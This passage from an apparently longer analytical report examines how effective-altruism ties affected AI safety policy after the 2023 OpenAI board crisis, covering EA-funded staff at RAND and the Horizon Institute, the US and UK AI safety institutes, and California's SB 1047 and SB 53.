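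European officials used the crisis to argue for regulation. The European Union was finalising its AI Act, and France, Germany and Italy had written a paper proposing that makers of large general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of stricter statutory rules. The European Parliament wanted binding rules, and one of its negotiators had called the paper "a declaration of war", according to Silicon UK's *Sam Altman Ouster Adds Fuel To EU AI Regulation Debate*. Brando Benifei, who co-led the Parliament's negotiations, said the events at OpenAI showed that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders". Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, made the same point about depending on a few influential companies. Neither mentioned effective altruism in the remarks reported in Fortune's *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into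 the limelight* (2023).

CEPA's *AI Drama Rocks Both Sides of the Atlantic* suggested that the affair might derail the three governments' plan. On 8 December, less than three weeks after Altman's return, negotiators agreed on an Act with binding duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most capable. This was much closer to the Parliament's position, though the Act kept codes of practice as a way for companies to show that they comply. The crisis probably had little to do with the outcome. Benifei had wanted binding rules all along, and there is no sign that any government changed its vote because of the crisis. France was as interested in recruiting OpenAI's staff as in learning from the crisis, and its digital minister publicly invited Altman and his team to move there. But the crisis did not seriously set back AI regulation in Europe, since the rules became stronger while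 the EA story was at its height.

The effect is harder to find in Washington. Altman had been the industry's favourite witness since his first Senate hearing in May 2023, and Axios' *AI may have lost its poster boy in DC* (2023) discussed whether his dismissal would end that role. OpenAI announced his return the next day. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI three weeks before the crisis, and his administration continued to carry it out. By late January 2024 it was requiring the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the Commerce Department. Congress passed no broad AI safety law in the following year, but it had not been close to passing one before the crisis. No legislator is known to have cited the OpenAI board as the reason for turning against a safety bill.

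Despite the stigma, at least some senators saw Toner, the director at the centre of the supposed coup, as a useful witness. A Senate subcommittee invited her to testify in September 2024 about AI companies as a former insider. She and McCauley had by then argued in *The Economist* that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves and that governments should regulate them. Their argument was more persuasive because they had tried self-governance and lost. Altman conceded part of it in a podcast interview that came up at the 2026 trial. He said the board had the legal ability to dismiss him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*.

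The clearest damage was to safety-minded boards. Investors and employees learned that they could overrule a nonprofit board in under a week, and future directors learned the risks of trying to oppose them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI risks at OpenAI, testified that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. By the end of 2024 the company had dissolved both her team and its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. OpenAI finished converting itself into a more conventional for-profit business in October 2025. The people best placed to object had gone, but some of this would have happened anyway. Campbell had watched the company shift from research towards products over several years, and ChatGPT's success had given it customers to satisfy.

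The dismissal can hardly have affected EA's reputation with the general public, since so few people knew what the movement was. It probably did real harm among technology executives and investors, because it was the second story, after FTX, in which effective altruists appeared to wreck a valuable company, though no survey of that group has measured this. The correction to that story also came late. WilmerHale's findings appeared almost four months after the dismissal, and the sworn testimony came after two and a half years.

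## EA-funded policy staff in Washington and London, 2023–2025

Open Philanthropy, a funder tied to effective altruism (EA) and now called Coefficient Giving, had already paid for AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies by November 2023, when two directors with EA ties lost their seats on OpenAI's board. It had also given millions to RAND, a think tank that helped the White House draft President Biden's executive order on AI. This funding is the strongest evidence for the view that the EA association helped AI safety policy. It also led opponents to allege hidden influence, as they were still doing in 2026.

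### How the money reached policymakers

Congress has few staff who understand AI. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million to pay for fellows with that expertise, and the programme became a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon trains people with technical backgrounds, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and helps them get one- or two-year placements in government or at think tanks, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people on such placements in government.

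Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that more than a dozen Horizon fellows were in place. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department and the two congressional committees most involved in AI rules.

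Horizon received another $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who also provide most of Open Philanthropy's money. The figure comes from the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable review written for donors, reports that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service afterwards.

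RAND received more. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) records a $5.5 million gift in April 2023, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records $10.5 million that October. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both sums as he chose, and put them into a policy training programme, a research fund, RAND's graduate school and a centre for China studies. Politico also found a $10 million biosecurity grant made in May 2023, which brings the year's total to $26 million. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, based on tax filings, puts Good Ventures' gifts to RAND at $39.3 million over 2023 and 2024.

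Matheny was the first director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. He then worked on technology policy in Biden's White House. Until the end of 2023, he sat on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

### RAND and the executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4, on safety, required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests, and required companies with very large computing clusters to report them. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to develop safety standards.

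Matheny told colleagues at an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". In December, Politico reported that RAND staff, including its senior information scientist, had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. A RAND spokesperson said its staff had only made initial recommendations for some provisions. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the commerce committee, described both accounts in a September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

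Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher, had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before Biden signed it. By itself, this overlap is weak evidence that RAND supplied the text, because Alstott and Matheny had both worked in Biden's White House and officials there may already have agreed with them. But RAND admits to some involvement, so the dispute is only about how much of the text it supplied.

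The effect of Open Philanthropy's money is harder to determine. The $10.5 million gift came in the month Biden signed the order, too late to have paid for much of the drafting, though the April gift could have. RAND said its rules prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon, told VentureBeat in January 2024 that officials had worked on AI safety "long before self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington". Beall ran a company that sold AI testing to the government, so he had a business reason to stress the expertise of people outside EA.

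Biden would probably have issued an order on AI without RAND. The order called for more than 100 actions by federal agencies, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) lists privacy, algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs among its subjects. RAND probably contributed more narrowly, through staff who could turn a general worry about dangerous models into specific reporting rules and who knew whom to send them to.

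Alstott had less success in Congress. In April 2023 he emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, another philanthropic group, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. His testimony that September impressed at least one senator, Mitt Romney, who said it "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". But Congress never passed a licensing law. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* quotes Representative Lori Trahan complaining in 2026 that no federal law yet governed how companies build, test and deploy the most powerful systems.

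### The charge of hidden influence

Politico's October 2023 investigation made the network widely known in Washington. Among the critics it quoted, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows would lead Congress to neglect bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". Biden's executive order on AI, signed two weeks later, addressed catastrophic risks without neglecting discrimination and privacy.

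Other critics objected to the funding. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest. Open Philanthropy had ties to two AI companies through its grant to OpenAI and Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask where they came from, and called for full disclosure.

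Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the organisation had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows. He called the idea that money motivated its funders or grantees "misguided", and argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any profits from his stake in Anthropic into philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

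These replies answer the charge of personal greed better than the charge of secrecy. Zwetsloot would not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not say how much it had spent on fellows since the first grant. Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that applicants did not have to hold any particular worldview. Alstott had asked people to keep his licensing plan "off the public internet". RAND explained that the plan was not yet final, but such a request is very useful to an investigative reporter.

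However, much of the supposedly hidden network was public. Politico found many of the fellows' placements on Horizon's website, and Open Philanthropy published its grants to RAND. The network also did not simply do what AI companies wanted. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". The fellows also disagreed among themselves. The Washington Examiner found that some had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI or opposing burdensome regulation.

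Conservatives soon took up the story. The Daily Caller News Foundation described what Politico had found as the work of a "left-wing" philanthropic organisation. *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (The Federalist, 2024) criticised the "infiltration" of government by "hardcore Effective Altruism ideologues". Raji and Venkatasubramanian had worried that EA would distract Congress from regulating the technology companies, but the new critics used many of the same facts to argue against regulation.

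Cruz turned the complaint into an official inquiry. In July 2024 he wrote to four agencies to ask who was paying the people carrying out Biden's order (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, 2024). In his letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he described Moskovitz as a leader of the "Effective Altruism" movement. But he raised the same objection to Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had helped fund White House science staff, without linking him to EA. In his September letter to Matheny, he mentioned EA only once, when describing a former OpenAI director, and gave far more space to alleged censorship. Cruz would probably have made his case without the EA ties, although they made it more colourful.

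Politicians continued to work with Horizon despite the coverage. By 2025 it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which would be unusual for a left-wing network. Senator Jim Banks, one of the Republicans, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not tell the Washington Examiner whether its fellow had worked on the bill. Conservatives who are hawkish on China often want tighter controls on chips, as many effective altruists do, and that shared aim may have mattered more to Banks than who paid the fellow's salary.

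Horizon's funding became harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both manage donor-advised funds, which can pass on gifts without naming the original donor. Such funds are common and have ordinary uses, but they make it harder for Horizon to answer critics who already accuse it of concealing its backers.

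### The dispute at NIST

The government created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023 to carry out parts of President Biden's executive order on AI. In mid-December, House Science Committee members from both parties wrote to NIST to complain that it had not been transparent about its plans to fund research for the institute and had not announced a competitive process for the grants. RAND was a possible recipient, and press coverage of the complaint emphasized its EA ties.

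Committee members still supported the institute. In February 2024 Haley Stevens, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, who had both signed the December letter, led a request for $10 million to establish it (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). Three members of each party signed. The committee later approved a bill to set up a centre for evaluating the safety and reliability of AI (Tech Policy Press, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*). Its members wanted NIST to follow normal procedure, and would have had grounds to complain about a grant awarded without competition to any think tank.

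Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) reported that Senators Heinrich, Rounds, Young and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the commerce committee, had also asked for the same sum in January. The offices of Heinrich, Rounds and Young had hosted Horizon fellows, as had Cantwell's committee. Senators interested in AI were the most likely both to want a fellow and to support the institute, so these placements don't show that the fellows were behind the letter.

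In March 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo wanted to appoint Paul Christiano to a post at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had helped invent the standard method of training chatbots with human feedback. He also had long-standing ties to EA and had put the chance of AI "doom" at about 50%. In VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*, two anonymous sources said that NIST staff were threatening to resign because they feared his association with EA and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

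This account comes closer than most press coverage to showing that an EA association affected insiders, because the objection was to the association itself. But it rests on two unnamed sources, and no named employee confirmed it. Some of the anger may also have been about procedure or method, since one of the sources complained that Christiano had been rushed through hiring. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who thought Christiano "extremely qualified" for parts of the job, said he understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive about measuring "hypothetical risks". They could have had the same worry about a candidate with no connection to EA.

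Raimondo appointed Christiano head of AI safety the following month, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. There is no public record of a wave of resignations. Staff views of EA did not change the decision, although they may have made Christiano's job harder. Slashdot covered the appointment under the headline *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, which misstated his role, since Elizabeth Kelly ran the institute and Christiano ran only its safety work.

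### The British institute

Christiano had already advised the British government, where people with EA ties had just as much access. Tiratelli (2023) had warned about this from the left that April in *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up*. At about the same time, according to Time, the entrepreneur Matt Clifford was helping to design what became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Clifford then represented Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in preparations for the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

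Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) appeared two days before the summit and made much the same case as Politico. One of the taskforce's two expert researchers, David Krueger, had received about $2.3 million from EA bodies. Christiano had publicly supported EA and been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and his research organisation was a partner for the summit. The article also reported that DeepMind's founders had invested in Clifford's company, but this is a tie to the AI industry and little evidence of EA influence. The government did not answer questions about how it would handle conflicts of interest.

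At the summit the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, with a mission to test new models and research how to keep people safe from them. Labour kept the institute after winning the general election eight months later. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better fitted the institute's focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. He said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and he did not mention effective altruism. He also kept the concern most closely associated with the movement, writing that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. On the day of the change, the UK government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, a company with ties to EA, which suggests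 that the new name was not meant to distance the institute from the movement.

The new name shows that "security" was easier to defend than "safety" in early 2025. The promise to stay out of free speech answered an objection that American conservatives such as Cruz often raised, and Kyle made the announcement days after an international AI summit in Paris, so he may have had the Trump administration in mind. The institute's work also changed. Kyle set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, and AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the closer partnership with the defence ministry's scientists.

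The institute has kept growing. In September 2026 Andy Burnham's government made Jade Leung the institute's vice-chair and an adviser to a new AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung had worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit with EA funding. FedScoop reported that Cruz asked the US Justice Department in November 2024 whether the centre should have registered as a foreign agent. A month after Leung's appointment, the government promised the institute another £120 million, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

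Several factors probably helped the UK's AI Security Institute survive. A Conservative government founded it and a Labour one adopted it, so neither party had a reason to abolish it as the other's project. It tests models and advises ministers but isn't a regulator, so AI companies had less reason to fight it, though this has become a weakness as more people call for regulation. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a "delicate path" between the companies and those calling for regulation. The government also employs its staff directly, which makes them a less promising subject for an exposé than Senate aides whose salaries come from a billionaire.

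### What lasted and what did not

The comparison suggests that EA ties alone could not sink a policy. Similar people, including Christiano himself, helped to build the safety institutes in both countries, but only the American one faced a hostile new government. The policies and programmes linked to EA-funded staff fared as follows:

| Policy or programme | Link to EA funding | What happened |
|---|---|---|
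| Executive Order 14110 | RAND drafts, mainly for Section 4 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Licences for advanced AI | Alstott's plan | Congress never passed it |
| Biden's rule on chip exports | Staff from CSET | The Trump administration rescinded it |
| US AI Safety Institute | Christiano led its safety work | The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 |
| Horizon fellowships | First funding | Continued in both parties' offices |
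| UK AI Safety Institute | Advisers with EA ties | Renamed, then expanded |

Trump did not cite effective altruism as a reason for revoking Biden's order. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, arguing that it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and Cruz made a similar argument at greater length in his letters. A Republican president would very likely have revoked a Democrat's order on those grounds even if Open Philanthropy had never funded RAND.

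The threat to the American institute in February 2025 also had little to do with its connections. The administration was planning to dismiss probationary employees across the government, and most of the institute's staff were new, Fortune (2025) reported. The same cuts threatened the NIST staff who ran subsidies for semiconductor factories. The institute survived, and in June the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The order that introduced government testing of frontier models was no longer in force when Trump signed his own order on testing them in 2026.

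The chip rule is a less clear case. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traced it partly to Benjamin Buchanan, whom Matheny had brought from CSET to the White House in 2021, and noted that Anthropic had lobbied to keep the controls. Buchanan replied that he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same hiring law. The article appeared well after the administration had rescinded the rule, so it cannot explain that decision, but it shows that a policy's origins can still be attacked after the policy is rescinded.

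On the evidence up to 2025, AI safety advocates gained more from these ties than they lost. By spending a few tens of millions of dollars, they placed trained staff in important offices and helped shape a presidential order. The order lasted less than fifteen months, but many of the staff and both institutes remained after it ended. The charges of hidden influence embarrassed the network but did not clearly lose it any votes, appointments or budgets. The full damage may have come later, because the grants and job histories that reporters assembled in 2023 were available to anyone in the White House who wanted to attack EA. Open Philanthropy and Horizon could have weakened those attacks with little effort by publishing who paid each fellow and how much.

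## California's SB 1047 and SB 53, 2024–2025

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund openly co-sponsored California's SB 1047, a bill to make the developers of the most powerful AI models guard against catastrophes. The group's funding was similar to that of the EA-funded network in Washington, which critics accused of shaping AI policy out of sight. The legislature passed the bill by large majorities in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a lighter bill on the same subject, also written by state senator Scott Wiener.

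Most objections to SB 1047 were about what it required of companies, and SB 53 had different requirements. Some opponents of SB 1047 also attacked its sponsors' ties to effective altruism (EA), which were much less visible in the campaign for SB 53. Because the bills differed in both ways, comparing them does not establish that EA ties caused SB 1047 to fail.

### What SB 1047 required

The bill applied only to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million worth of computing power to train. The largest models of early 2024 had used about a tenth as many calculations. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) sets out the duties as they stood in June. The developer of a covered model had to:

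- protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut down any copies it controlled;
- write a safety protocol that named the tests it would run, and follow it;
- keep the model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm";
- report safety incidents to a new state agency within 72 hours;
- pass an outside audit, starting in 2028.

"Critical harm" mainly meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or damage of at least $500 million from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model committing serious crimes on its own. The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the model's development cost, not counting salaries, and up to 30% for a repeat violation.

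The bill also protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It provided for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups. The committee's staff called the requirements "not onerous". *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) described them as "the bare minimum for effective regulation".

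### How the bill began and passed

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and its sponsors are outside groups that help draft it and lobby for it. One of SB 1047's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit led by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. The other two were Encode Justice, a youth movement founded by teenagers, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wanted the benefits of AI to be shared widely.

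Scott Alexander, a blogger close to EA, published the supporters' account in Astral Codex Ten, relying mostly on anonymous sources. He says someone asked a former girlfriend of his to explain AI risk to a state senator, who took it seriously. He also cites a *New York Times* report that Wiener got the idea from "A.I. salons" in San Francisco. According to Alexander, CalCompute came from Economic Security, whose wish list the supporters merged with their own.

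The policy writer Dean Ball, a leading opponent of SB 1047, gave a less friendly account in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, an article for the technology publication Pirate Wires. He wrote that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy and had drafted the bill "in all but name". He traced Wiener's links with EA to housing. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to campaigns for building more homes, one of Wiener's main causes, including $500,000 to a group that sponsored one of his housing bills.

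A supporter and an opponent of the bill therefore agree that people around EA helped get it onto the agenda. Without them, Wiener might still have written an AI bill, but probably not one about catastrophes caused by future models.

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists ten amended versions. The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May. Opposition then grew quickly. In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), an Encode Justice official said he had not expected such a large counter-offensive.

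EA's supporters also campaigned openly for the bill. A post on their online forum, *Californians tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047*, asked readers to contact their legislators. But Anthropic, the AI company with the closest EA ties, would not support the bill as written. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that such regulation was premature, and in July the company asked for changes.

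Wiener made many of these changes. In August he removed the agency that would have overseen developers day to day and replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones. The attorney general could also no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, while Elon Musk, who owned the rival company xAI, supported it. Opposition from three of the largest developers made it hard to portray the bill as their attempt at regulatory capture, though some opponents still did.

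The Assembly passed the bill by roughly three to one, and the Senate approved the final text 29–9. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine during the months when EA's role became a public issue. Even if hostility to EA explained all eight extra votes, which is very unlikely, it would not have stopped the bill. Party affiliation probably explains more of them, since KQED reported that the Assembly's appropriations committee had already split along party lines.

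### Objections to the bill's substance

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li was probably the bill's most influential critic. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm the…*, Li (2024) objected that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable for other people's misuse of it, which no developer could fully predict. She also argued that programmers would hesitate to build on open models, which anyone can download and modify, if a "kill switch" could delete their work.

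Her point about the kill switch was out of date by the time she published it in August, because the June amendments had limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. Her point about liability was much stronger, and the bill's own supporters had noticed the problem. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for a modified model unless whoever modified it used at least 3 × 10^25 calculations, about 30% of the threshold for a covered model. Yet small changes can alter how a model behaves. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that GPT-4 had reportedly been trained on about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), while OpenAI said about 200,000, or 65 million times fewer, could begin to change a model's behaviour. The staff doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range, and left the threshold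 for the new agency to revise.

Many opponents objected to the cost of the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) told Wiener in a letter that it would "hinder innovation and investment". Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, said that companies like Google can set up compliance systems much more easily than start-ups can. Wiener replied that start-ups do not spend $100 million on training a model. This answered the concern about direct costs, but a start-up that builds on another company's open model could still lose out if that company stopped releasing its models.

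Others thought the bill addressed the wrong dangers. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms "entirely theoretical". In a letter to Wiener released by House Science Committee Democrats, Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley Democrat in Congress, complained that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs.

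Dislike of EA could have played a part here without anyone mentioning the movement, since existential risk is the concern most closely associated with it. Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. Eight months earlier, members of that committee had complained about research funding at the US AI Safety Institute, when RAND was a possible recipient, so her staff had reason to know about EA's role in AI policy. A later letter by Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) also cited work by Deborah Raji, one of the researchers who had criticised the EA-funded fellows in Congress.

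But Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo gave detailed reasons for opposing the bill. They argued that scientists did not yet have reliable tests for dangerous capabilities, and that controlling physical materials was the best protection against biological weapons. They also supported the bill's whistleblower protections and praised the August amendments, which they would have had little reason to do if they objected mainly to the sponsors.

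### Objections to California acting alone

Lofgren and Eshoo also thought that Congress should handle the matter. They pointed out that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption, but said the national interest in AI was strong enough that the state should defer. Industry groups had warned since April of a "patchwork" of inconsistent state laws.

Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill, and that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it. She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and cited Li as an authority. Pelosi may have had another motive, because Wiener wanted her seat in Congress and might have had to run against her daughter for it. She told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections". She could have opposed the bill for either reason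 without having an opinion about EA.

The argument about jurisdiction would have applied to almost any state law on frontier models, whoever sponsored it. Some people in industry who made the argument probably hoped that Congress would pass nothing, but that hope would also have given them a reason to oppose a state bill from any sponsor.

### Attacks on the sponsors

Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, saw a list of EA-affiliated organisations that supported the bill and commented, "EA just doing EA things." Experiments by Barnes and colleagues on personal attacks suggest that such mockery would change few minds. Its main effect was to show people who already disliked EA which side to take.

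Ball's attack was more serious because he used EA as evidence of what the bill would do. He wrote that many effective altruists consider open models a threat to all life and want a monopoly or the government to control AI. He added that advocates who draft a law often get jobs enforcing it. On that view, enforcers would be expected to read vague clauses in the way most hostile to open models. In Cohen's terms, Ball offered EA as a group cue for reading an ambiguous text. His argument weakened somewhat in August, when Wiener removed from the bill the agency that would have issued much of the guidance.

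Ball overstated how isolated the supporters were when he wrote that almost everyone relevant outside the EA community opposed the bill. Its registered supporters included many small AI safety groups, but also the state council of the Service Employees International Union and the Latino Community Foundation. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA joined them later. The registered opponents included the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, a trade group for roadworks equipment, and these two groups are unlikely to have cared who had funded the Center for AI Safety.

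The most damaging charge was that Hendrycks had a financial interest in the bill. While it was going through the legislature, he co-founded a start-up that tested the security of AI systems, and Pirate Wires pointed out that companies might buy such services to comply with the law. No one showed that he had written the bill to create customers, but in the experiments by Barnes and colleagues, this kind of charge did far more damage than mockery.

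Hendrycks responded by announcing that he would give up his stake. Alexander values the stake at about $20 million and regards the decision to give it up as proof that Hendrycks cannot be bought. Ball acknowledged the announcement but still used the episode to show how easily such conflicts arise. Hendrycks also said that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content".

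The bill's critics had financial interests too. Fortune (2024) reported that Li's AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Andreessen Horowitz was one of its investors, and neither Li's article nor Pelosi's statement mentioned this. Either side could therefore use the conflict-of-interest charge to discredit the other, but there is no sign that it changed a legislator's vote on this bill.

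### What the official record shows

The analyses of SB 1047 for the Senate Judiciary Committee and the Assembly's privacy committee do not discuss EA. The Senate committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for the bill's first hearing, names the Center for AI Safety as a co-sponsor and quotes its one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The staff treated the statement as a sign of expert agreement because leading researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it. When an industry group called the dangers imaginary, the staff replied that the industry's leaders had publicly said otherwise. In the legislature, the Center's work on extinction risk seems to have helped the bill.

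Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not mention EA, the sponsors or their funding. He gave three main reasons for the veto:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.
- It took no account of whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for important decisions.
- Regulation should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do and how that is changing.

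He also rejected two of the opponents' arguments. He disagreed with those who saw "no problem here to solve", and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. These statements suggest that he was not trying to distance himself from people who worry about AI catastrophes.

Newsom's veto message was public, so he was unlikely to say in it that he disliked the bill's sponsors or owed favours to its opponents. Alexander thinks Newsom did owe the opponents favours and was hiding it. He calls the stated reasons insincere and doubts that anyone wanted the bill to cover small models. The industry coalition had made a similar argument in April, writing that small models "can present much greater risks" than large ones. So Newsom did not invent the argument, though Alexander may be right that no one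 using it wanted stricter rules for small models.

### Why supporters think it failed

Alexander thinks Newsom vetoed the bill because wealthy allies asked him to. He names the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. He thinks something similar is probably true of Tan and of Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. He found Andreessen Horowitz's campaign the most aggressive but doubts the firm had the most influence on Newsom. These opponents won, he says, because they had spent decades building political influence, while the AI safety movement had only just started.

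This account comes from the losing side, and no document or admission from Newsom's office confirms it. The bill's supporters would also rather blame donors than their own reputation. Still, Alexander's sources had worked on the bill for months and had good reason to notice if the governor's aides were objecting to EA, and he reports no such objections. Tan is the closest thing to a link between the attacks on EA and the veto, since he mocked the movement in public and may have had the governor's attention. But Y Combinator also objected to the bill's text and had an interest in protecting the start-ups it funds.

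Public opinion did not force Newsom to veto SB 1047. Each side had a poll, but according to Alexander, the opponents' poll described the bill in such hostile terms that the result meant little. Supporters then worked with opponents to find wording that both sides accepted, and in that version Californians backed the bill by 62% to 25%, with strong support in both parties. Alexander's parody of the opponents' question mentions lost innovation and a giant bureaucracy, but not EA. If the parody is roughly fair, the people trying hardest to turn voters against the bill did not think EA worth mentioning, which makes sense because so few voters had heard of it.

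The fight also seems to have changed, at least for a while, how some people on the left saw AI safety advocates. Many socialists had suspected them of exaggerating the dangers of AI to advertise it. Alexander was surprised by how fairly two socialist magazines, *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs*, covered the bill, and he thinks the campaign proved that "doomers" would oppose large technology companies.

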